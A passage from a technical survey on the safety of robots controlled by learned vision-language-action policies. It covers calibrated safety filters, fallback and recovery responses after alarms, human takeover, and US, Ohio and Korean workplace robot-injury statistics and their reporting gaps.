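Statistical guarantees can survive, but they promise less. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's allowance, which isn't a limit on collisions. Mootz and colleagues come closer. They give every proposed action a risk score and set the threshold from n actions known to be hazardous. If δ is the tolerable chance of accepting a hazardous action, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

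k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The ranking argument used for monitors' false alarms now limits missed hazards. With 598 hazardous actions and δ = 0.02, k is 11, and a new hazard has at most an 11 in 599 chance of scoring below the threshold. This holds however poor the network is, provided that new hazards come from the same conditions as the old ones. A poor network merely refuses more safe actions.

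The test used a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze with one block in an unpredictable place. The table compares filters based on the world model that planned the ball's route with filters based on a separate network trained only to recognise danger.

| Measure | Planning network | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hazardous actions accepted when the block caused the hazard | 15.3% | 2.9% |
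| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached (72% without a filter) | 39% | 72% |

Both filters roughly met the 2% limit, but the one based on the planning network missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The network discarded the block when compressing the images, although it was visible in them. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one. It met its limit on average by catching nearly all the collisions with walls, so meeting the limit would not ensure the safety of a person's hand in the block's place.

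The limit also applies to each hazardous action separately, so a robot that proposes many of them will eventually carry one out. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the limit on random actions, not on those a planner or VLA would choose. Extending it to a planner's actions is still future work.

### The premises, and what breaks them

Each proof relies on the same four premises, and a novel situation can break any of them.

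| Premise | Situation that breaks it | Possible reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot measures the state correctly | A glass jar or thin wire that the sensor misses | Error margins; a different kind of sensor | Objects that every sensor misses |
| The model of motion holds | A full flask, a stiff bag or a wet floor | Worst-case braking; comparing predicted with actual motion | Loads or floors worse than the assumed worst case |
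| Someone specified the hazard | Hot oil that spills without any collision | Treating unknown objects as obstacles; labelling more kinds of failure | Hazards nobody thought of |
| A safe state exists and is reachable | A finger already caught in the gripper; a humanoid on a staircase | Choosing the safe state for each task; refusing actions that leave no way back to one | Situations that begin outside the recoverable region |

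The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to add error margins. Suppose the load might halve the robot's braking and its sensor might misjudge distance by 5 centimetres. The safe distance at 1 m/s is then 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.65 metres. If only 0.35 metres are available, the robot must slow to 0.68 m/s. The guarantee holds only for loads and errors within the chosen limits, and a robot that allows for every conceivable load will hardly move.

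*RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that a physical fault can change a machine's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and proposes a robust version meant to handle physical and software faults together. An unexpected load, though not a fault, raises the same difficulty because the fallback controller must cope with a robot that differs from the one its designers modelled.

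Copies of a network share its mistakes, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor. The filter of Park, Zhang and colleagues is not fully independent in this way, because it relies on the VLA's internal attention. It must let the gripper touch the target object, so it uses that attention to identify the object and remove it from the list of obstacles. If the VLA misinterprets the instruction and moves toward the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting that object. The filter treats everything as an obstacle when the attention signal is unclear, but the signal can also be clear and indicate the wrong object. The filter's detector is trained to find objects that a robot can handle, so it may also miss a person's hand.

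The assumption that a safe state exists gets the least attention in these experiments, because a simulated arm can nearly always just stop. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil needs a plan for setting the pan down level that works with the stove, table and people where they are at that moment. A predictive filter could check that such a plan exists before the robot lifts the pan, but only if someone has specified that tilting the pan is a hazard.

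## Experiments on what the robot does after an alarm

A correct alarm helps only if the robot then does something safe, and stopping isn't always safe. Researchers have compared several responses, mostly on simulated and laboratory arms run by learned policies. Much of the work on fallback plans instead used drones and a simulated aircraft, in which a conventional controller steers and neural networks interpret the surroundings. Very few of these trials had a person within the robot's reach.

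### Eight possible responses

The examples in the table are illustrative and don't come from accident reports.

| Response | Usually safe when | Makes matters worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place with the brakes on | The arm is bolted down and holds nothing dangerous | The gripper has closed on a hand and keeps squeezing, or a hot tool is left touching something that burns |
| Hold position under power | The load would fall if the power went off | The motors or joint sensors are at fault, or a mobile robot is blocking an exit |
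| Slow down | The danger is uncertain and there is still room to stop | A hand is already within the stopping distance |
| Retreat along the known path | The path was clear a moment ago | Someone has stepped in behind the arm |
| Put the load down | A clear, level surface is within reach | A hand is on that surface, or lowering the load would spill it |
| Try a recovery | Nobody is near and the object is harmless | The robot misreads the scene and keeps moving |
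| Ask a person nearby | The robot can wait safely | The person has to reach into the workspace to help |
| Hand over to a remote operator | The robot can wait safely and the cameras show the whole scene | The connection is slow, or the person in danger is out of view |

A robot can also try several responses in turn. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a fixed sequence of four for when no proposed action passes the safety check. The robot brakes to a stop, reverses briefly to the last state that offered a safe action, plans again with more candidates, and finally requests a human operator. Stopping first makes sense because it takes the least computation. But the scheme assumes that engineers have verified braking for every state the robot may be in, which is hard for an arm that could be holding almost anything. Developers must also report how often the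 robot falls back alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly.

### Holding still or backing away

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to respond to an unsafe command. A metal object that comes close to both terminals of a charged battery can short-circuit it. In the paper's simulation, OpenVLA carried objects past such terminals, and a safety filter rejected any command that would bring the object too close. The four responses were to hold the arm still, move it away, pick an acceptable action from a list ordered by closeness to the policy's command, or compute a small correction to that command.

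Over 192 matched episodes per comparison, holding still lowered the success rate by 28 to 30 percentage points relative to retreating and did not reduce the hazard. The two minimal corrections left substantially more hazard than retreating. Holding still probably did worse because the policy received almost the same images in the next cycle and output the same forbidden movement again. The minimal corrections probably did worse because they kept the object near the edge of the danger zone. Retreating had an advantage in this setup because the terminals were the only hazard and nobody could walk up behind the arm.

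*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, by Landeg and Tambe (2026), tests a retreat that needs no map of the hazard. When a small network predicts failure from the VLA's hidden states, a controller replays the arm's recent motion backwards and lets the policy try again. The controller reverses the motion the arm achieved rather than the motion the policy commanded, because otherwise a blocked arm would undo a movement it never made.

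On LIBERO's longest tasks, with 2,500 simulated attempts per policy, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA (a small VLA), from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. These are net gains. If a policy alone succeeds in a share S of attempts and fails in a share F, and the retreats rescue a fraction c of the failures but spoil a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

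cF − bS

On the LIBERO-Object suite, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would lower the success rate even if every failure were rescued. One setting, with a lower alarm threshold and longer retreats, cut π0.5's success rate on the longest tasks by 1.9 points. The controller interrupted π0-FAST in 33.7% of attempts at these tasks, although the policy alone failed in only 14.7%, so more than half of the interrupted attempts would probably have succeeded anyway.

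On a physical robot, replaying the gripper's commands in reverse would add a hazard. If the robot had just released an object, the gripper would close again at the same spot, where someone may be reaching for the object.

*SafeLoop* is one of the few papers so far to measure hazards separately from task failures. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict collisions, drops and similar events, and how soon they would happen. About once a second, another network lets the policy continue, saves the current arm position, or returns the arm to a saved position. Over 384 simulated rollouts per method, the share in which OpenVLA-OFT's arm collided, got stuck or moved uncontrollably fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. They also ran 25 rollouts on each of three physical tasks, and report that hazards fell by roughly 70% overall.

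Lou and colleagues argue that robots need recovery, because rules that only stop them leave them stuck. That is true for finishing the task, but their system still needs to be able to stop the robot as a fallback, because it does not move the robot back if it finds no collision-free path, and one decision per second is too slow to react to a hand that appears in front of the gripper. A saved position is "safe" only in the sense that the predicted risk there was low. In simulation, the software could also restore an earlier state directly as a last resort, which no physical robot can do.

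### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

A retreat fails if the way back is no longer safe, so some controllers keep a fallback plan ready throughout normal operation. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) did this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, using model predictive control (MPC), which replans at every step. Their controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that share a first action, so the robot can switch to the fallback at the next step. The fallback must reach a safe state using only sensors that still work if the neural network fails.

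In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road using a camera to locate itself. If the camera system failed over the road, landing straight away would create a new danger. The controller therefore kept a landing area on the near side within reach until it found a plan that could reach the far side. With a simpler controller that looked for a landing place only after the camera system failed, the drone came down in the road.

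The larger test used a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its network had learned to estimate the aircraft's position from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the tests included bad weather. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, Sinha and colleagues ran 900 tests. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in braking would otherwise have failed, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. The method doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

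Braking was the only fallback for the aircraft, but a drone may have several landing sites to choose from. AESOP, the system in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* by Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), uses a fast detector to compare each scene with the drone's past observations. If something looks unusual, a slower language model assesses whether it matters and which landing site to use. While the model runs, the drone follows a path that keeps all the sites within reach, usually by slowing down.

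In 500 simulated scenarios, with 1.5 seconds allowed for the language model, the drone reached the chosen site every time. The 2023 method, which makes no allowance for the model's delay, succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and a planner that began only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%. The 100% figure doesn't measure whether the model chose a good site. In a separate text-based test, the most accurate model dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies and reacted to 10% of the harmless ones. The 1.5-second allowance was also optimistic, since GPT-3.5 averaged 3.1 seconds in the hardware tests and GPT-4 averaged 18.9. Newer models may be faster, but the guarantee still requires a reply within the planned time.

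*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a method that runs slow AI model queries before any alarm. During normal flight, the models identify possible landing sites and list dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature", taking 3.7 to 15.7 seconds per query. After an alarm, the drone needed 0.011 seconds to check a location against these dangers and an average of 1.28 seconds to plan a route.

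The accuracy of the danger check depends heavily on which model converts scene descriptions into numbers. On data from a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction, balanced accuracy was 90% with the best of three such models and 66% with the worst. Asking a slower reasoning model directly produced a balanced accuracy of up to 87%. A planning time of 1.3 seconds may suit a drone that can hover, but a gripper moving at half a metre per second would travel 65 centimetres during planning, so an arm near people would have to stop before planning.

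Later systems shorten the delay or provide a default that needs no model:

- *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a library of fallback manoeuvres in parallel and chooses among them within milliseconds on average. It worked in five simulation studies and on a mobile robot and a drone, but engineers still have to supply a library that covers enough situations.
- *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses a vision-language model to choose a ship's manoeuvre after an alert. If the model replies too late or in an invalid form, the ship holds its position and notifies a remote operations centre.
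- *ActFovea* (2026) protects VLAs against disturbed camera images. It tries a corrected image and accepts it only after checking the action chunk that results. If the images have frozen, it gives up on recovery and starts a limited shutdown procedure, which it did in time in every trial.

### Recovery with another learned policy

Without help, learned policies seldom recover from their mistakes. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often policies corrected themselves after a failure partway through a task. π0.5 did so in 30.8% of cases, Wall-X in 20.5%, ACT in 6.5% and SmolVLA in 3.2%. The samples were small; ACT recovered in 2 of 31 cases. *LIBERO-RECOVER* suggests that policies often don't check whether an action worked. One simulated robot that was supposed to open a drawer made a placing movement near a plate instead.

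*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a second policy for recovery. An AI agent built a simulated copy of the workstation, caused failures there, and developed ways to correct them, such as pushing down a ring that had caught on the tip of a peg. On the physical robots, a vision-language model calls the recovery policy when it detects a problem. The model then compares the scene with the starting images to check that another attempt is possible. If the recovery fails, a person demonstrates the correction, which becomes training data.

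The experiments covered four tasks on two-armed robots, with 20 attempts per task. Further training on the robots' own experience and on human corrections raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding the recovery policy raised it to 87.5%. The gain from the recovery policy is eight more successes in 80 attempts, which could partly be chance. It is also a net figure, so it doesn't show whether the recoveries caused any new failures.

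The obvious objection is that a recovery policy is also a neural network and can meet the same unfamiliar state. It applies most strongly to *VLA-Corrector* (2026), where the same unaltered π0.5 that got into trouble also produces the recovery actions, with only an extra prompt to guide it. There are several replies:

- Train the recovery policy on failed scenes, as Liu and colleagues did. A fallen cup is then familiar to the recovery policy even if the task policy has never seen one. This covers only the kinds of failure that someone has produced or demonstrated.
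- Bring the robot back to a familiar state. Retracing the arm's path does this physically, though the objects may have moved. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) instead gives the VLA a familiar state to aim for, but the VLA still has to find its way there from an unfamiliar one.
- Use a different kind of controller. *VLCP* (2026) rewrites the robot's control code after a failure and recovered from 27.3% of failed grasps, typically after three rewrites. Code doesn't share the policy's habits, but it may rely on the same cameras.
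- Check the result and call a person if the recovery didn't work.

These responses make recovery more likely to succeed, but none of them makes it safe to attempt beside a person. The robot should therefore begin a recovery only after reaching a safe state, and under the same independent limits on speed and force as in the original task.

### Asking for help and handing over control

Robots can ask for help selectively instead of raising an alarm whenever they are in doubt. In hardware tests, the robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) asked a clarifying question when it was unsure what the person wanted, and requested physical help only if none of its sampled actions would do the task. This took less human effort than letting people step in whenever they saw fit, or requesting help whenever networks disagreed. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports that, in an offline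 simulation of a robot exploring an area, a learned rule led to shorter recovery times and more progress per alert than a fixed threshold. On five physical tasks, the automatic agent in *UniIntervene* (2026) cut human intervention during training by 57% compared with an established method.

Such studies usually report the share of robot steps under human control, which is a poor guide to staffing. One takeover of 30 seconds and thirty takeovers of one second give the same share, but the second pattern is far more disruptive. Liu and colleagues report enough detail to estimate a rough hourly rate. In a 14-minute session with four robots, the task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, so at most nine needed a person. That is fewer than ten such episodes per robot-hour, which is still a lot for a shop or factory. On one task, a human took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training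 and in none of seven in the fourth.

People controlled the robots for 11% of the combined robot time in that session. At that rate, one person looking after four robots would be busy 44% of the time, and one looking after nine would be busy nearly all the time. If robots need help independently, two or more of four will need it at the same moment about 6% of the time, and two or more of nine about 26%. Each robot must therefore be able to wait safely until the person is free.

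The wait for an operator matters even when each operator has only one robot. Suppose a remote operator needs five seconds to notice the alarm, understand the scene and take the controls. A gripper moving at half a metre per second would travel 2.5 metres in that time, so the robot has to stop before the handover. After the handover, communication delay limits how fast the operator can safely move the robot. If the video and commands together lag by 0.3 seconds, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 3 centimetres before a correction reaches it, even if the operator reacts instantly. There is much less evidence on real takeover times than on success rates.

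Human supervisors are also imperfect. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people watched simulated robots during training and tended to step in when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A supervisor watching for stalled progress could miss a robot moving smoothly towards someone's hand. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) distinguishes a full takeover from shared control, in which the person adjusts movements that the policy still generates. A full takeover is better after a safety alarm, since the policy may be at fault.

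### A part slips near a worker

Suppose a VLA controls an arm bolted to a workbench. The arm is carrying a 2-kilogram metal part sideways at half a metre per second, 30 centimetres above a tray, and a worker's hand is resting 40 centimetres ahead. A sensor in the gripper detects that the part is slipping. To avoid reacting to noise, the monitor waits for three readings, which takes 0.06 seconds.

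The robot has no time to consult a language model, so engineers must choose the first response in advance. Opening the gripper would drop the part, and cutting the power might too, depending on the gripper. The fallback controller therefore discards the rest of the action chunk, keeps the gripper closed, and brakes.

Braking hard can shake the part loose. Stopping in 0.1 seconds requires a deceleration of 5 m/s², which raises the force the grip must withstand by about 12%. Braking over 0.4 seconds raises it by less than 1%, but the arm travels 13 centimetres after the slip begins instead of 5.5. The gentler stop is better when the worker's hand is 40 centimetres away. If the hand were 10 centimetres away, the arm would have to brake hard and risk dropping the part. A separate protective stop is needed in case the worker reaches towards the arm.

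If the part falls immediately, it reaches the tray in a quarter of a second, before any of these responses can help. The only protection then is a layout that keeps hands and feet out from under the load.

The stopped arm is safe only for the moment, because the part may keep slipping. The robot signals the worker to step back. When an independent sensor confirms that the area is clear, the fallback controller lowers the part straight down at 10 centimetres per second, which takes three seconds. It opens the gripper only when the tray is carrying the weight, then applies the brakes. The robot can stay like this indefinitely, because the arm is empty and still. If the worker doesn't move away, the arm keeps holding the part and calls for help.

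Before a restart, someone should find out why the part slipped, such as oil on its surface or worn gripper pads. A trained person who stands outside the arm's reach and can see the whole workspace should authorize the restart. A remote operator could do this only if the cameras showed the whole workspace. Neither the policy nor a vision-language model like the one in *Recova* should be able to authorize a restart. The model in *Recova* checks whether the task can continue, but it doesn't check whether everyone is clear of the arm.

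Resetting the stop should only permit a restart, and a separate command should start the motion. European machinery law already applies this rule to emergency stops. The policy then starts from a familiar position with new camera images, and runs its first cycle at reduced speed. If the same kind of part slips again, the robot should stay stopped until a maintenance worker has fixed the cause. An automatic restart is easier to justify when the robot has stopped only because someone walked past, since nothing has gone wrong with the load or the policy.

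## Injury and death statistics from workplaces

At least 24 of the 41 people known to have died in robot accidents at US workplaces between 1992 and 2017 died during maintenance, which is one reason the rules for restarting a stopped robot matter so much. Death records, injury reports and insurance claims cover far more robots and years than any laboratory trial, but almost all of those robots appear to have been conventionally programmed. The figures therefore help explain how people end up within reach of a moving robot, but they don't measure how often learned policies hurt people.

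### Deaths in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles a census of fatal work injuries from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The census had no separate code for robots in the years covered by *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), so Layne searched its short written accounts for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot was involved. Layne worked at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety.

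He found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. For scale, EHS Today's *Fatal Occupational Injuries Decline Second Year in Row* (2026) gives 5,070 deaths from all work injuries in 2024 alone. Of the 41 deaths:

- 34 involved stationary robots and 7 involved mobile ones.
- In 32, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.
- 24 happened during maintenance. The accounts describe the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

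The maintenance figure is a minimum because some accounts are too short to show what the person was doing. Maintenance appears in the accounts of 8 of the 19 deaths from the first 13 years and 16 of the 22 from the last 13. The census allowed much longer accounts from 2011, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean maintenance became more dangerous.

Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it off during such work. This protects people equally well whether a fixed program or a neural network controls the arm. But a learned policy could make the hazard more common even if it never hits anyone in normal operation, because every jam or dropped part may bring a worker within reach. The packing robot in the earlier example raised 116 alarms a day. If a worker had to reach in after each one, there would be 116 chances a day for the robot to restart while the worker was within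 reach.

### Severe injuries and compensation claims

US employers must report amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

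Finger amputations may be so prominent partly because employers must report a lost fingertip but not a badly bruised hand that a clinic treats the same day. Sanders and colleagues conclude that robots need guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and feet. This matters for learned policies too, because a sensor that reliably recognises a standing person may still miss a hand reaching past a box.

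The largest US dataset comes from Ohio's state insurance fund, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,399 claims that matched a keyword search. Three reviewers read each claim and found that 1,076 involved a robot.

Most of the injuries were minor. In 85% of claims the fund paid only for medical care, and the worker missed seven days or fewer. The other 159 claims accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million total cost, and six workers who could never return to any job accounted for almost half of it. A count of claims alone doesn't reflect these differences in severity.

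The share of mobile robots also varies widely, from 6% of the Ohio claims to 17% of the deaths in Layne's study and 30% of the severe accidents in the OSHA data. Mobile robots became more common over time and the OSHA data are the most recent, which may explain some of the difference. But the three datasets cover different employers and degrees of harm, so the percentages don't establish a trend.

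### What counts as robot-related

In 2017, NIOSH announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 (NIOSH, 2017). They used the same census as Layne, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). Layne covered two more years but found 20 fewer deaths, so his count must exclude at least 20 of the deaths NIOSH identified.

Layne doesn't explain the difference, but he probably used a stricter definition. For example, he excluded accounts that mentioned a robot only as part of the victim's usual job. NIOSH has since adopted his figure of 41 deaths in its overview *Robotics in the Workplace*. Layne thinks 41 may be too low, because his search left out terms such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot".

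His definition would still include someone who fell from a height while repairing a robot that never moved. Other accidents are even harder to classify. EHS Today's *Robot Safety* (2018) describes a worker at a Nissan plant who replaced a robot's motor and then restarted a conveyor, which cut off three fingers of a technician on the floor above. A keyword search for "robot" would return that account, although the robot did not injure anyone.

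A robot-related claim in the Ohio data does not necessarily mean that a robot failed. Overexertion, including back strain from lifting robot parts or loading a machine, accounts for 20.6% of the claims. The robot had no power in 18.8% of claims, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had power in another 32.7%.

The published totals don't show how many people were in contact with a robot that was switched on. Of the 1,076 claims, 623 involved contact with an object or equipment, and 522 involved a robot known to have power. The number with both features must be at least

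623 + 522 − 1,076 = 69

and can't be more than 522. The true share is thus somewhere between 6% and 49%, before allowing for the claims where the power status is unknown. Even within this group, some workers may have walked into an arm that was moving exactly as programmed, or hit something other than the robot.

Suresh and colleagues classify 75.7% of claims as involving "collaborative" applications, but their category includes ordinary tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling. The data also start in 2001, years before arms designed to work beside people became common, so the figure doesn't show that such arms caused three-quarters of the injuries.

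### Did safety standards halve the claims?

Annual robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. In manufacturing they fell from 68 to 23. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards published in 2006, 2011, 2012 and 2016 may have contributed. They also credit better technology.

The claims data can't show whether standards helped, though they may well have. The number of claims depends on how dangerous each hour near a robot is and on how many such hours people work. Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate injury rates because they had no reliable count of employees, and their data also lack counts of robots and hours of exposure. If claims halved while the hours people spent near robots doubled, each hour became about four times safer, but if the hours also halved, each hour was as dangerous as before.

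The number of robots probably grew, since annual installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. That makes a falling injury rate per robot plausible, but it doesn't identify the cause. Several other explanations would fit the same decline:

- Ohio's factories employed fewer people near robots.
- Large employers left the state fund and insured themselves.
- More reliable robots jammed less often, so workers entered the cells less.
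- Workers became less willing to file claims for minor injuries.
- The pandemic reduced production in 2020, the final year.

Claims from the service sector rose from 6 to 8 a year, but these numbers are too small to serve as a comparison. The sector's label is also misleading, because 98 of its 158 claims over the whole period came from temporary agency workers in manufacturing settings.

Layne's data show no similar fall in deaths, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13. If the deaths were independent random events, these counts would be compatible with anything from a drop of about a third to a doubling. They give little support to the idea that robot deaths halved, although more detailed accounts in later years may have made deaths easier to find.

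A better test would compare robot injuries with injuries from other machines at the same factories, before and after each factory adopted a robot standard. If both fell equally, something other than the standard was probably responsible.

### Other countries and robotic warehouses

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all of which injured an operator. In 191 cases the robot trapped or crushed part of the body, and in 134 it collided with someone. Of the accidents, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% during operation. Those during operation typically happened when something had gone wrong, for example when a worker removed a foreign object without stopping the robot. This resembles the US pattern.

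The totals may be unreliable. Lee and colleagues report between 27 and 49 accidents a year, but also cite an earlier study that found 273 between 2011 and 2015, or about 55 a year. If both studies had counted the same thing, only 96 accidents would remain for the other six years, an average of 16 a year, which is well below the stated minimum of 27. Either the studies define accidents differently or one of the numbers is wrong.

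Lee and colleagues attribute 237 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone entered a dangerous place. This classification records what the worker did, but not why the robot could still move when the worker got there. Another category, with 35 cases, combines worker mistakes with robot malfunctions, so it can't be used to count robot failures.

Japan classifies robots separately when it records a death. A notice from the labour bureau in Shizuoka, 静岡労働局's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), lists "industrial robot" as the cause of a June 2025 accident whose victim died the following January. The entry gives the time, industry, workplace size and type of accident, with a short description, but has no field for how the robot was controlled. Because victims can die months after an accident, as in this case, counts for a recent year can still rise.

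Suresh and colleagues cite a study that links robots to a 5% fall in disability among workers in Germany, but this measures general health, not robot injuries. They list the US, Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Finland as countries where researchers have examined robot deaths and injuries. The list omits China, which installs more industrial robots than any other country.

Robots may reduce injuries overall even if they cause some. The International Federation of Robotics article *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* reports that increased robot use in European industries between 2011 and 2019 was associated with reductions of about 4.3% in death rates and 3.2% in injury rates. These rates cover injuries from every cause, so a robot that takes over heavy lifting can lower them even if it occasionally crushes a hand. The federation represents the industry, and the statistical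 association doesn't establish what caused the reductions. Suresh and colleagues summarise less uniformly favourable research, in which injury rates in developing countries rise in the first years after robots arrive and fall later.

Data on robotic warehouses are especially thin. Only 4 of the 1,076 Ohio claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined. This is weak evidence that warehouse robots are safe, because most very large employers insure themselves and don't appear in the state fund's data. The biggest robotic warehouses probably belong to such employers.

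### No field for the controller

None of these datasets shows whether a learned policy was in control. The table compares what they do contain.

| Dataset | What it counts | Cases | Average per year | Information about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, US, 1992–2017 | Deaths with a confirmed link to a robot | 41 | 1.6 | Type given in 30 cases |
| Sanders and colleagues, US, 2015–2022 | Accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports | 77 | About 10 | Stationary or mobile |
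| Suresh and colleagues, Ohio, 2001–2020 | Insurance claims of any severity | 1,076 | 54 | Mobility, and power status in two-thirds of cases |
| Lee and colleagues, South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured an operator | 369 | 34 | Malfunctions partly mixed with workers' mistakes |

Few, if any, of these cases could have involved a VLA, since all four datasets end by 2022 and π0 appeared in 2024. Layne judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots. The lack of known VLA injuries in these statistics is therefore not evidence that VLAs are safe.

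Newer data collected in the same way wouldn't solve the problem, because the records contain too little detail. Ohio's accounts are one to three sentences long. The US death census removes brand names and other proprietary information, so a researcher couldn't search it for a particular robot or AI model. The injury report for an accident at Tesla's Texas factory, quoted by Fortune (2023), listed a "laceration, cut or open wound" from a robot. That description would be the same whether the robot ran a fixed program or a neural network.

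Researchers can sometimes learn more from longer reports. *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorts 303 accident reports into seven types, including unexpected activation, faulty commands, and sensor and signal communication errors. These types come closer to describing what went wrong in the machine. But a learned policy that mistakes a hand for a cup may have received a correct command and accurate images, in which case the error is in its network.

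### A new US code for robot failures

Starting with the 2023 data, BLS uses a revised coding system that adds "Autonomous or robotic system failure" as a contributing factor. It also distinguishes more clearly between injuries during a machine's normal operation and injuries during maintenance or malfunction.

This should make some robot accidents easier to find, but the new entry records a failure without identifying the type of controller. The correct code is also unclear when a robot running a learned policy hits someone while its computer, cameras and motors all work properly, so one coder might call it a system failure and another normal operation.

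The change also makes trends harder to follow. BLS warns in its *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual* that the 2023 figures aren't continuous with earlier ones, so a jump in recorded robot accidents that year could come from the new codes alone. The data on non-fatal injuries may also still omit what the worker was doing at the time. BLS codes this for deaths, but in its 2020 *Request for Comment* it had no plans to do so in its national injury survey. Without that information, researchers can't separate maintenance accidents from the rest.

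### What a useful record would contain

A record that could distinguish learned policies from programmed robots, and help explain an accident, would need at least the following.

| Information | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Type of controller at the moment of injury | Whether a fixed program, a learned policy, a fallback controller or a remote operator was moving the robot |
| Robot model, software version and policy version | Whether accidents cluster in one product or follow an update |
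| Sensor readings, instruction and motor commands from the last half minute | Whether the robot missed the person, misread the task or failed to carry out its command |
| Stop response | What triggered the stop, how long it took, how far the robot travelled and what happened to its load |
| The person's task | Whether they were working normally, clearing a jam or passing by |
| Hours of operation, and hours with someone within reach | How the number of injuries compares with the exposure |

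The log should record the policy version, because one arm can run a fixed program in the morning and a VLA in the afternoon. It should also contain the action chunks the policy produced, as well as the images it received, because a policy like π0 can produce a different movement when run again on the same images.

Comparing injury rates requires both hours of operation and hours with someone in reach, as an invented example shows. A programmed arm runs behind a fence for 8,000 hours a year, and workers spend 20 of those hours inside the fence. An arm run by a learned policy works for 2,000 hours, always beside someone. If each arm injures one person, the learned policy's injury rate is four times as high per hour of operation but one hundredth as high per hour with someone in reach. One injury each is far too few to support either conclusion, but even with thousands of injuries, the ranking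 would depend on which hours the employer had recorded.

Existing proposals cover only part of this list. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed accounts in OSHA's reports. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number, which would help identify a faulty product but wouldn't show what software the robot was running. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* identifies the lack of standard robot codes as an obstacle to counting accidents.

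In Europe, the incident-reporting rules due by August 2028 under the amended Machinery Regulation could produce the first systematic records of injuries involving learned controllers. But if those rules don't cover a policy that moves an arm within independently assessed limits, an injury from that arm might be recorded as an ordinary robot accident.

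## Reports of individual accidents and near misses

Unlike the statistics, a report on a single accident can show why someone was close to the robot, what made it move and what stopped it. The best-documented cases involve factory arms, driverless vehicles and an automated storage system, and none of the sources identifies a learned policy as the controller. The cases are still relevant because robots with learned policies rely on the same kinds of gates, sensors and restart rules. For humanoids, the main public source on near misses is a lawsuit whose claims are unproven.

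### Early deaths inside the barriers

According to *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1987), Robert Williams, a Ford employee, entered the third level of an automated storage area on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, gives the date as 25 January and says that Williams had gone in to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system wasn't working. Nobody found him for half an hour, so no colleague was there to press an emergency stop.

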